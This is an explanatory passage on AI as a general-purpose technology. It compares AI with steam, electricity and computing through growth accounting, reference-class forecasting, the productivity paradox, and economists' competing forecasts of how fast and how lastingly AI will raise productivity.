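# General-purpose technologies as a reference class for AI's economic impact

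## General-purpose technologies, productivity and forecasting from past cases

A general-purpose technology is one that most of an economy comes to use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors using it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples. Each took decades to raise the amount people could produce in an hour of work. Since late 2022, when the chatbot ChatGPT brought artificial intelligence (AI) to a mass public, economists have debated whether AI belongs with these three and, if it does, what its economic effect will be. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, calls AI "plausibly the newest" general-purpose technology in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), a paper for the Economic Innovation Group. Forecasters who accept that description often turn to the older technologies for evidence, because AI's economic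 record is only a few years long.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in a paper that circulated from 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995. They identified three characteristics of such technologies, which Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies*, label pervasiveness, improvement and innovation spawning. The electric motor, for example, has all three.

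The electric motor spread to nearly every kind of factory. Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate that electricity's share of horsepower in the median American manufacturing industry rose from about 1% in 1894 to a little under 70% in 1929. The motor also kept getting better and cheaper to run. Alternating current and the Niagara Falls power station, which opened in 1894, made electricity cheaper to produce and easier to send over long distances, so motors could be used profitably in more places. The motor's users also came up with inventions of their own. Textile mills at first replaced the steam engine with one electric motor that turned the same overhead shafts. Later, manufacturers designed less centralised factory layouts that steam could not have served, and once small motors spread after 1915, inventors began to produce electrical appliances for the home.

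Inventions by a technology's users matter most for growth because they lead to further improvements in the technology itself. A better motor gives machine-builders a reason to design new machines around it. Those machines widen the market for motors, which gives motor-makers a reason to improve motors again. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb distinguish general-purpose technologies from other useful ones by this loop between the producing and using industries. The loop works against the usual decline in returns to research within a single field.

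On most accounts, the light bulb is an important technology but not a general-purpose one. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) points out that almost all work needs light, so the bulb had a substantial effect on output. But once every workplace had bulbs, there was little more to gain from them directly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that electric lighting made workers 5% more productive and took 20 years to reach everyone. Annual productivity growth would be about a quarter of a percentage point higher for those 20 years and then return to its old rate, while output per hour would stay 5% higher permanently.

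A general-purpose technology produces many temporary boosts to growth, which overlap as each new use spreads. The core technology also keeps improving, so the level that productivity is heading towards keeps rising. Baily and colleagues contrast this with an "invention of a method of invention", such as the compound microscope, which makes research itself more productive. Such an invention can raise growth for even longer because it lowers the cost of every later discovery that depends on it.

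These distinctions are not sharp. Baily and colleagues concede that demand for light bulbs helped bring about central power stations, and Jovanovic and Rousseau observe that most technologies have each of the three characteristics to some degree. Deciding which technologies count as general-purpose is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and economists dispute several candidates.

### Measuring productivity

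Economists usually measure a technology's economic effect by labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. It can rise for different reasons. Suppose a bakery makes 20 loaves per hour of work. If the owner buys a second oven and output rises to 24 loaves an hour, the gain comes from capital deepening, which is growth in the amount of capital each worker uses. If the owner instead rearranges the kitchen, and the same bakers reach 24 loaves an hour with the original oven, the gain comes from a rise in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

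Growth accounting splits the growth of a whole economy in the same way. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, sets out the standard method. In words:

growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of hours worked) + growth of total factor productivity

In symbols, with Y for output, K for capital, L for hours worked, A for total factor productivity, s for capital's share of income and Δ for the change over a year:

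ΔY/Y = s × ΔK/K + (1 − s) × ΔL/L + ΔA/A

Using income shares as weights assumes that markets are competitive, so that each input earns roughly what an extra unit of it adds to output. Statisticians can measure every term in the equation except the last, which they find by subtraction. Economists therefore also call it the residual, or the Solow residual after Robert Solow. It includes the effects of better technology and organisation, as well as any errors in measuring the other terms.

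Say that output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, and that capital earns 30% of income. Capital then accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. The remaining 1.1 points are growth in total factor productivity. Taking the growth of hours away from both sides gives the version for labour productivity:

Δ(Y/L)/(Y/L) = s × Δ(K/L)/(K/L) + ΔA/A

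In the example, output per hour grows by about 2% and capital per hour by about 3%. Capital deepening therefore contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 percentage points, and total factor productivity again contributes the remaining 1.1.

Actual figures look much like this. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), labour productivity in American private business outside farming rose by 2.2% in 2025. Capital deepening accounted for 0.9 points of that and total factor productivity for 0.8. Another 0.4 came from a change in the make-up of the workforce, such as its age and education, which official statisticians count separately. (The parts fall slightly short of the total because of rounding.)

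Economists divide the terms further to isolate the contribution of a single technology. In the version Crafts uses, a technology such as computing can raise labour productivity in three ways. Firms buy more computers per worker, which is capital deepening. The industry that makes computers becomes more efficient, which raises total factor productivity there. Firms that use computers may also reorganise their work and get more out of all their inputs, which raises total factor productivity in the rest of the economy. For AI, the equivalents would be spending on chips and data centres, progress in making chips and models, and changes in how firms that use AI organise their work.

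The arithmetic also explains why a conspicuous technology can add little to productivity growth. If one kind of capital earns 0.5% of national income, 20% annual growth in the amount of that capital per hour worked adds only 0.1 percentage points to labour productivity growth. Once that capital earns 5% of income, the same 20% growth adds a full percentage point.

Crafts warns that the method measures how much of the growth that took place came through a given technology, not how much slower growth would have been without it. If nobody had built steam engines or computers, some of the money would have gone into other equipment, which would also have raised output.

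### Why a percentage point matters

Forecasts of AI's effect often differ by a percentage point or less of annual growth, but that difference can compound into a large gap in income over a working life. An income of $50,000 growing at 2% a year reaches roughly $90,600 after 30 years (a multiple of 1.02³⁰, or about 1.81). At 3% it reaches roughly $121,400 (1.03³⁰, or about 2.43), which is 34% more. The United States is currently near the lower rate, judging by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which covers output per hour in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

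How long the extra growth lasts matters as much as its size. An extra percentage point of annual growth that lasts ten years leaves income about 10% higher than it would otherwise have been, and one that lasts twenty years leaves it about 22% higher. This is why economists care whether AI will raise growth briefly, like the light bulb, or for longer, like the electric motor.

A few forecasters discuss explosive growth, in which world output grows by more than 30% a year, or about ten times the usual rate. At that pace the world economy would double in less than three years.

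### Forecasting from a reference class

In 2003, in advice that *The outside view* quotes, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo recommended that people forecasting a new venture start with past cases rather than with the venture's own plan, people and foreseeable obstacles. The forecaster first picks a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one for their outcomes to be informative. The forecaster then works out the range of those outcomes, including how many cases went well, how many went badly, and by how much. The last step is to judge where in that range the new case probably belongs, given whatever is special about it.

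Planners of large public works adopted reference class forecasting because their own estimates were often too optimistic. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, after research on how inaccurate demand forecasts for such projects had been. The method is meant to avoid planners' biases by basing forecasts on the outcomes of earlier cases. It still depends on which cases are chosen, a choice Lovallo and Kahneman considered partly an art. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, note that its validity and limits remain open questions even for building projects. Applying it to general-purpose technologies is harder because perhaps only three have well-measured economic effects, whereas a railway planner can look up many earlier railways.

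A reference class of general-purpose technologies could yield three predictions about AI. The first is how long AI will take to have its main effect on productivity. Crafts estimates that steam took about 80 years in Britain after James Watt's engine, and that electricity took about 40 years in America after the first commercial power stations. The second is how quickly people will adopt AI. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that electricity had reached nearly 70% of American households 35 years after its arrival, which they date to 1894, and that personal computers were spreading through homes at about the same pace. The third is how much AI will raise growth. Syverson estimates that annual growth was 1 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a decade or two in past booms.

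Turning these numbers into a forecast requires judgement. A forty-year lag from the release of ChatGPT would put AI's main effect in the early 2060s. But Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether AI is a new general-purpose technology or a continuation of the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s. If it is a continuation, much of the lag may already have passed. Forecasters must also decide how far to depart from the historical range because of AI's peculiarities, and they cannot determine this from the past cases.

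Jovanovic and Rousseau used the history of electricity to forecast the effects of computing. They concluded that the two eras were alike in the ways that mattered, and expected growth in the first half of the twenty-first century to exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s. The economist Robert Gordon thought computing was less important than electricity and would not produce such growth. Growth so far has been closer to what Gordon expected. American labour productivity grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973, but by only about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and, by Syverson's estimate, about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. Jovanovic and Rousseau's forecast runs to 2050, but growth would have to be remarkably fast from now on for it to prove correct.

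### The productivity paradox

Computing first made economists think hard about delays in productivity gains from new technology. Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* of 12 July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The line, which Reed College's *Case of the Day* reproduces, became widely quoted. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* contrasts annual productivity growth of 3.4% in the post-war decades with 1.2% between 1979 and 1997, when American businesses were buying computers in large numbers.

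Economists named this mismatch the productivity paradox. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed several explanations for it. The first was that computers made up a small share of the nation's capital stock, so they were not really "everywhere" in the sense that matters for growth. Labour productivity growth did rise to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, but then it fell again. Crafts compared computers with steam, which had raised productivity much more slowly, and wondered whether the real paradox was that people had expected so much of computers so soon.

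In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) notes that the phrase has come back into use to describe AI's modest contribution to productivity so far. Kishtainy expects the full effect to take time, though perhaps less than with earlier technologies, and doubts that self-improving machines will soon make comparisons with the past useless. Other forecasters dispute each of these judgements, and their views fall into three broad positions.

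Many economists expect AI to follow the course of steam, electricity and computing, with a long delay while firms reorganise and then a modest rise in growth. Others agree that AI is a general-purpose technology but expect its effect to arrive sooner than in the earlier cases, or to last longer because AI also makes research more productive. Still others think AI does not belong in this class, because it may replace human labour in general and speed up its own improvement, and that growth could then far exceed anything in the historical record.

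## The case that AI will follow the same course

The simplest reason to expect AI to repeat the history of steam, electricity and computing makes almost no use of facts about AI. The economist Robin Hanson sets it out in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. (GPT in the title stands for general-purpose technology.)

### Hanson's argument

In the post, Hanson mostly takes for granted the first premise, that AI is a general-purpose technology. The second premise is that such technologies took decades to have a large effect, because firms had to reorganise their processes and build complementary capital, the other assets needed to profit from a new technology. The third is that a forecaster can ignore the technical details of AI. Nobody can foresee all the uses of such a general technology, so Hanson looks for conclusions that hold regardless of how it is used. Hanson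 worked as an AI researcher until 1993, follows the field less closely now, and says that following it closely "isn't actually needed to see the big picture here".

It follows that AI will take decades to have a big economic impact. By "big" Hanson means large enough to notice in the growth of GDP or in the share of people who work. Millions of people paying about $10 a month for chatbots falls far short of that, but a productivity boom of ordinary historical size would be enough. The definition is slightly ambiguous because data centres count towards GDP as firms build them, and Syverson's Economic Innovation Group paper notes that by 2025 AI-related building was "unmissable" in American investment figures. Hanson's argument is about the value firms get from using AI, so a construction boom alone would not refute it.

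Hanson cites the dot-com years, when enthusiasts said that a new economy had made the old rules obsolete. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian argued in their book *Information Rules* that established economics explained much of what was happening. The internet did change the economy, but later than the enthusiasts had said. Hanson also counts four cycles since 1900 in which share prices and excitement about automation rose and fell together. The first three ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and Hanson expects the fourth to end soon. These cycles are weaker evidence, because the crash of 2000 came in the middle of the 1995–2004 productivity boom, so investors can lose confidence while a technology is raising productivity.

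The third premise is the most open to challenge. Earlier technologies took effect slowly because people had to reorganise firms around them. If AI systems could redesign a firm's processes themselves, their technical abilities would matter to the forecast after all. Hanson does consider one objection about AI's special features, from Andrew McAfee, who expects AI to spread faster because it travels over the internet and understands ordinary language. Hanson replies that earning money from AI takes much more than that, and that many who have tried say it is hard.

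### AI as a "normal" technology

Hanson's argument does not explain what will slow AI down. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer an explanation in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and they expect it to change the economy through the same stages as earlier tools. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

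They distinguish three of these stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use them. Diffusion is the wider social process by which more people and firms adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not produce a sudden change in the economy.

Diffusion depends on how fast people and organisations can change, and the essay states that it "occurs over decades, not years." Its main example is factory electrification, which brought large gains only after factories changed their layouts. A company can release an AI product to everyone overnight, but its users still have to change their habits and learn where it fails.

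Safety concerns slow diffusion further where mistakes can have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that would not exist when the tool was supposed to give its warning.

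Innovation has a different limit, the need to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours because simulated games are quick and losing does no harm. The developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for the next version. This took more than two decades because safety limited how far they could expand the driving in each round. Even where safety is not at stake, much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

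This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust test scores as a guide to economic effects. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving. It is a much weaker measure of the ability to prepare a legal filing, which has no single right answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that invention slows down when researchers crowd around the same ideas. AI researchers, for example, sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for many decades. The essay also cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations across 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. This argument is the weakest part of the case, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not depend on it, since they maintain that AI's effects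 would be gradual even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

The essay also argues that change will not be sudden, because the set of economically valuable tasks keeps shifting as automation advances. Once machines can do a task, it becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do, some of which may not exist today.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor have revised the view

Some readers began to view the essay more favorably in August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that these readers had misread the essay. Its forecast of slow effects never assumed that AI would stop improving, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough changes the case for it.

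The guide also splits diffusion into early adoption, in which individuals learn to use a product, and adaptation, in which organisations and laws change. This makes four stages in all. Adaptation often requires collective action, which has no predictable timetable. For example, American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the four stages with language models, an AI code editor, individuals building simple apps, and extreme personalisation.

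Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, reached the public almost at once, yet nearly a year later fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. They argue that AI often speeds up parts of a job that are not bottlenecks, because earlier software has already made those parts faster.

Their largest revision concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. In the 2025 guide, they applied the thesis even to self-improving AI because they held that the main limits lie outside the technology. They conceded only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if such improvement came about. By July 2026 the exception was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called the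 framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. Narayanan still doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But this conditional forecast is narrower than the original, because many who think AI falls outside the class expect exactly that discontinuity.

Kapoor and Narayanan also separate their economic argument from their views on safety. In May 2026 they pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that grew out of their essay, that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because a criminal can misuse AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. They report that the writer Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about such risks, accepts their account of the labour market. Thompson cited average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and pay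 even in jobs that had looked vulnerable to automation. In October 2026 Narayanan was still defending the comparison with past technologies, in the Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

### Electricity as a guide for a central banker

Policymakers have begun to reason in the same way. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, based a February 2026 speech on the maxim that "transformations take time". *The AI Moment* (Daly, 2026) begins its history of electricity in the 1830s, when Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry generated electric current. Commercial lighting followed in 1879. Motors that drove individual machines began to spread in the 1900s and transformed factories in the 1920s, nearly a century after Faraday and Henry's work. American productivity then grew strongly until 1940.

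Daly compares today's uses of AI to early uses of the electric motor. Several financial firms use AI to review loan documents and check finished applications. This saves time and money but leaves the lending process as it was, much as a factory could replace its steam engine with an electric motor and keep the same layout. Larger gains would require redesigning lending around AI, and Daly allows that the current generation of AI may not prompt firms to do that.

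Asked whether AI will need as long as electricity did, Daly answers, "Maybe, but we are already well into it." In the speech, Daly dates AI's origins to the 1940s and 1950s. A ninety-year lag counted from 1950 would put the payoff around 2040, about two decades earlier than a forty-year lag counted from ChatGPT's release.

Daly uses the comparison to argue that a central bank that waits for official productivity figures may react too late. In the mid-1990s those figures showed little benefit from computers, and standard models suggested raising interest rates to keep inflation down. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, distrusted the figures, looked at what individual firms were doing with computers, and argued that productivity was about to rise. The Fed stayed patient and growth continued. Later revisions to the data showed that productivity had started to accelerate before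 1995. Daly wants policymakers to look at firms' use of AI in the same way.

### How large the effect would be

The historical cases also suggest how large AI's effect could be. According to Syverson's Economic Innovation Group paper, past booms added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for a decade or two. An extra 1.5 points a year for twenty years would leave output per hour about 34% higher than it would otherwise have been.

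Some enthusiasts expect AI to add 5 to 10 percentage points to annual growth for a few years. At 5 points, AI would match the total gain from the largest and longest of those booms in about six years. Syverson says that no whole economy has ever grown at such a rate, and doubts that the labour market could adjust to it, although it absorbed the earlier booms easily.

Syverson's statement about precedent needs a qualification. In a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, published in *Asterisk* magazine in June 2023, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that China, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong all had periods of double-digit growth. Those economies were catching up with richer ones, largely by adopting existing technology. Syverson's range remains the better guide for countries at the technological frontier, which have to wait for new inventions.

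### The steady trend

In *The Great Inflection*, Clancy and Besiroglu debated the effects of AI much more capable than today's, able to do most or all of the work that people do. They defined explosive growth as ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Clancy put the chance of this at only 10 to 20%, even with such capable AI, while Besiroglu put it at 65%.

Clancy's main evidence is that American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year throughout a century in which electricity, industrial chemistry and computing each transformed the material world. It would be hard to tell from a chart of economic growth alone when any of these revolutions took place.

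Clancy explains this with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose inventors must complete many different tasks to keep growth at 2%, and cannot skip any. Suppose also that invention gets harder, so every task needs 1% more hours each year. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the people who did them can move to the others. Each of those tasks then has about 1% more workers, which is just enough to offset the extra difficulty, so growth stays at 2% even though automation never stops.

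Even a big step in automation would have a limited effect on the pace of invention. If machines did half the tasks instantly, inventors would still have to do the other half. With twice as many people on each remaining task, progress would be twice as fast, which is a large change but far short of a tenfold rise.

Growth can depart from its past course in two ways. First, automation could speed up. If machines took over 10% of the remaining tasks each year, each task still done by people would gain about 11% more workers while its workload grew by 1%. The pace of invention would then rise by about 10% a year, provided that faster progress did not make invention even harder. Second, machines could take over every task, so that people no longer limit the pace of growth.

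Clancy doubts that either will happen soon, because of "a billion little bottlenecks", the many small constraints that AI does not remove. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. Many jobs require physical work as well as thought, and many professions require a licence. Some work is a contest in which one side's gain is another's loss, such as advertising by rival brands, so better AI on both sides may add little. Where an industry has no such constraints, its prices may fall so far that it shrinks as a share of GDP, which limits how much its rapid progress can add to total GDP.

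The steady trend is a problem for Syverson's range as well as for the enthusiasts. If electricity and computing are barely visible in the long-run figures, the next such technology might merely keep growth at 2% as the gains from earlier ones run out. Part of the difference comes from method, since a century-long trend smooths out booms that last a decade or two. Clancy does expect advanced AI to raise growth. Besiroglu disputes whether the trend applies at all, because past machines took over small pieces of work one at a time, whereas an AI that could do anything a person can might take over many at once.

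### What would count against it

Hanson suggests watching GDP growth and workforce participation. A clear change in either within the next few years that can be traced to AI use would contradict the claim that large effects take decades. Growth several percentage points above its earlier rate for more than a year or two would also put AI outside Syverson's range.

Weak productivity figures would be much less informative. Official statistics mostly do not count firms' spending on training and reorganisation as investment, so they tend to understate productivity while a new technology spreads. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that this understatement could last well over a decade for other technologies. The ordinary growth and low unemployment that Thompson cites are consistent with a slow technology, but also with the first few years of a faster one.

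Narayanan and Kapoor offer fewer dated predictions. When the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI rapidly surpassing humans, asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay does predict that diffusion will stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. If hospitals or courts handed important decisions to new models soon after their release, that would be evidence against this prediction. The essay also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The last two predictions mostly test their view that people can stay in control of AI, and bear only indirectly on how fast firms adopt it. If the framework fails, Narayanan and Kapoor expect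 it to fail "wholesale", because its parts depend on one another.

Clancy sees the rate at which machines take over tasks as the key indicator. In the model, automation speeds up before growth does, so a sustained rise in that rate would undermine the steady-trend argument while GDP still looked normal.

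## The case that AI will be a faster or more lasting member of the class

Some economists agree with Hanson that AI is a general-purpose technology but expect it to outdo steam and electricity. Some think firms will benefit sooner, mainly because AI is easy to distribute and use. Others think the benefit will last longer, because AI can help with research as well as production. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the other.

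### Why the gains might come sooner

Andrew McAfee, a researcher at MIT, wrote *Generally Faster* (2024) as a visiting fellow at Google. He argues that AI's economic impact will come quickly, and begins with two reasons electricity's was slow. Power companies had to build transmission networks, and manufacturers needed years to realise that electricity made conveyor belts, overhead cranes and assembly lines possible.

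McAfee thinks AI will largely avoid both delays. Its network already exists, so a company can release a new model as quickly as a web page, and each improvement reaches users everywhere at once. Most users can give it instructions in ordinary words, without learning a programming language. Much modern software comes in modules with standard connections, so developers can combine AI with it quickly. McAfee therefore expects transformative effects to begin this decade.

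These effects need not be large. McAfee cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI will add 0.4 percentage points a year to American growth over a decade, well below the 1 to 1.5 points that Syverson attributes to past booms.

McAfee's most direct evidence comes from early trials. Call-centre staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour, and the gains began to appear within a month. Programmers with an AI tool finished their tasks 56% faster. But McAfee says the greatest benefits will come from redesigning processes and whole organisations, which was only beginning in early 2024. The trials, like the loan reviews Daly describes, changed little about how work was organised.

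Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that adding economic value takes much more than language and internet access. This objection applies to the redesign stage but doesn't address everything McAfee says. The sentence Hanson quotes, from McAfee's summary for Google's blog, *A new report explores the economic impact of generative AI*, mentions only the internet and ordinary language. The full report's point about modular software is a better answer to Hanson because it concerns how quickly people can build new things around AI.

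The history of earlier AI mostly supports Hanson. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, could also be distributed over the internet. Amazon was using it to forecast demand by 2009, yet Baily and colleagues report that it began to spread beyond the internet giants only around 2018. Drawing on Bresnahan's work, they explain that it spread first among firms that had been digital from the start and had less to reorganise. Machine learning did require specialists, so its history does not test McAfee's point about ordinary language. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, is a better test, and the early results are weak. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using it saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. McAfee's point about the number of users has more support, although *The Rapid Adoption of Generative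 AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that Americans took it up at work only about as fast as they had the personal computer.

Kishtainy also expects the gains from AI to come sooner, but argues from history. Steam did little for British productivity until after 1830, whereas the gains from computing came with unprecedented speed, even though they seemed disappointing to Solow. Kishtainy concludes that societies have become better at exploiting new technologies. Nicholas Crafts, whose estimates of steam's effect appear above, drew the same conclusion in the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021). Crafts credits better science, more spending on research and development, and more sophisticated capital markets, and adds that machine-learning systems improve themselves over time.

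This inference depends on how one measures speed. Baily and colleagues point out that engineers had the transistor and the fundamentals of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge came some fifty years later. By that measure, computing was slower than electricity. But it was much faster than steam if speed means how much a technology adds to growth in its early decades.

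*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) explains why early contributions can differ so much. Between 1760 and 1800, the steam-engine industry's output was only about 0.2% of GDP, so even rapid progress in making engines hardly affected the economy as a whole. Software production is already about 4% of GDP in some economies, a share that steam engines took about a century to reach. Investment in knowledge, including research, design and marketing, is about 10 to 15% of GDP.

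If efficiency in an industry the size of early steam grows one percentage point a year faster than before, the whole economy grows 0.002 points faster. The same improvement in an industry that makes up 12% of GDP adds 0.12 points, even before other firms make more use of its cheaper products. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI will add as much as 1 point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. These estimates are high largely because they assume that AI improves the way firms produce new knowledge, which is also the assumption behind the argument that AI's gains will last.

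### Light bulb, dynamo and microscope

Baily and colleagues, of the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, compare generative AI with the light bulb, which raised growth temporarily, and with the dynamo and the microscope, whose effects lasted longer.

A dynamo turns a steam engine's motion into electric current, which wires carry to motors elsewhere in the factory. In most factories, this wasted less energy than shafts and belts. That gain alone would have run out, as the light bulb's did, but new factory layouts brought a further gain. Improvements in the core technology can add more uses. For example, chip-makers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip until processing power was cheap enough to put in toys.

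The microscope affects growth through research. Simple growth models take the arrival of new technology as given. Later models include a research sector that produces it, and better tools can make that sector more productive. The gain continues after every laboratory has a microscope, because each year's research still yields more than it would have without one. Hybrid corn, the classic example from the economist Zvi Griliches, was valuable in this way because it was a method that breeders could use again and again to develop better varieties for particular places.

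These invented numbers show how the three paths differ. The light bulb, as before, raises output per hour by 5% over twenty years. The dynamo starts with the same gain, but a new use of equal value appears every ten years until it has four uses. The microscope makes research 20% more productive in an economy where research accounts for one percentage point of annual growth, so it adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

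| Invention | Extra annual growth | Gain after 20 years | Gain after 50 years | Gain after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb | About 0.25 points for 20 years, then none | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Dynamo | About 0.25 to 0.5 points for 50 years, then none | 8% | 22% | 22% |
| Microscope | 0.2 points indefinitely | 4% | 11% | 22% |

The microscope has contributed the least after twenty years, but after a century it has caught up with the dynamo and is still adding to growth. In practice its effect might also fade. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, as in the model Clancy uses, a single improvement in research tools raises growth for a long time but not permanently, and researchers would need a series of better tools to keep growth higher.

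### Evidence that generative AI is both

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. The strongest evidence they find for the dynamo comparison is improvement in the core technology. They count only progress that gets more out of the same spending, since a model that is better because it cost more to train is not a productivity gain. The cost of training a comparable model halved about every eight months through 2024. The price of a given amount of computing also fell by a factor of almost 60 between 2007, when a $349 graphics chip could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and 2024, when a $299 chip could do 15.1 trillion.

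They also find many inventions that build on generative AI. ChatGPT counts as one because it gave the public a simple way to use models that had previously required some programming or a specialist website. Others include coding assistants, software that connects AI models to robots, and a tool that helps electricity-grid operators balance supply and demand. Widespread use is the hardest of the three characteristics to establish. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), the journal version of their paper, reports that about 17% of American firms were using AI in March 2026.

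The evidence that generative AI is a method of invention covers four parts of research:

- **Observation:** it can repair flawed telescope images better than methods that simply smooth over the gaps.
- **Analysis:** it can detect attitudes and biases in large bodies of text.
- **Organisation:** researchers can run some experiments on "digital twins", which are virtual copies of physical systems, and so need fewer laboratories.
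- **Communication:** it can draft literature reviews and grant applications, though checking the drafts may use up the time saved.

These examples show that AI can help with research, but not how much it helps. Baily and colleagues therefore look for signs that researchers are using it. Scientists accounted for 6.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude in data from 2025, about seven times their share of employment. But tasks related to scientific discovery made up only 0.9% of all requests, so scientists used Claude largely for other things. About 60 listed companies a quarter began to mention AI in connection with research on their earnings calls in 2023. American patents related to AI rose by half between 2018 and 2019 and have stayed at about that level. The patents are weaker evidence because they cover inventions in AI whether or not AI helped to make them, and because the rise came before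 ChatGPT.

None of these figures measures whether research has become more productive. Baily and colleagues cited a 2024 study by Toner-Rodgers in early versions of their paper, which reported that AI greatly accelerated the discovery of new materials. They dropped the study after Toner-Rodgers's own institution questioned whether the work was genuine. In September 2025 they wrote that credible evidence on the subject would be timely. They had found "substantial evidence" in 2025 that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, but in the abstract of the 2026 version they more cautiously call the evidence "suggestive".

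### What Crafts infers from the Industrial Revolution

AI could have a lasting effect even if growth is weak in its early years. Before 1830, steam had a limited impact outside a few industries, such as coal mining, cotton and metals, because the original low-pressure engines burned so much coal, according to the University of Sussex statement. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that Britain's Industrial Revolution was important less for rapid growth than for a new method of invention, which raised the long-run pace of technological progress. Kishtainy describes this method as finding ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products.

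Crafts suggests that AI might have a similar effect because it could be a general-purpose technology that also makes research more productive. In that case, it "may be the basis for a Fourth Industrial Revolution". The argument depends on AI improving research, and Crafts made it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

Bontadini and colleagues estimate that steam contributed about 0.01 percentage points to annual growth between 1760 and 1800, a figure that would have been a poor guide to the following century. But applying the same reasoning to AI makes the forecast hard to disprove, since decades of ordinary growth would be consistent with it. Measuring research productivity directly would give an earlier test.

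Few past technologies have been both general-purpose technologies and methods of invention. Bontadini and colleagues, adapting a scheme from Crafts and others, class steam and electricity as only general-purpose technologies, and hybrid corn as only a method of invention. They class computing and deep learning, the technique behind today's generative AI, as both. On this view, computing is the closest precedent for AI, and it is not especially encouraging because its productivity boom lasted only about a decade.

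### Fading gains from earlier innovations

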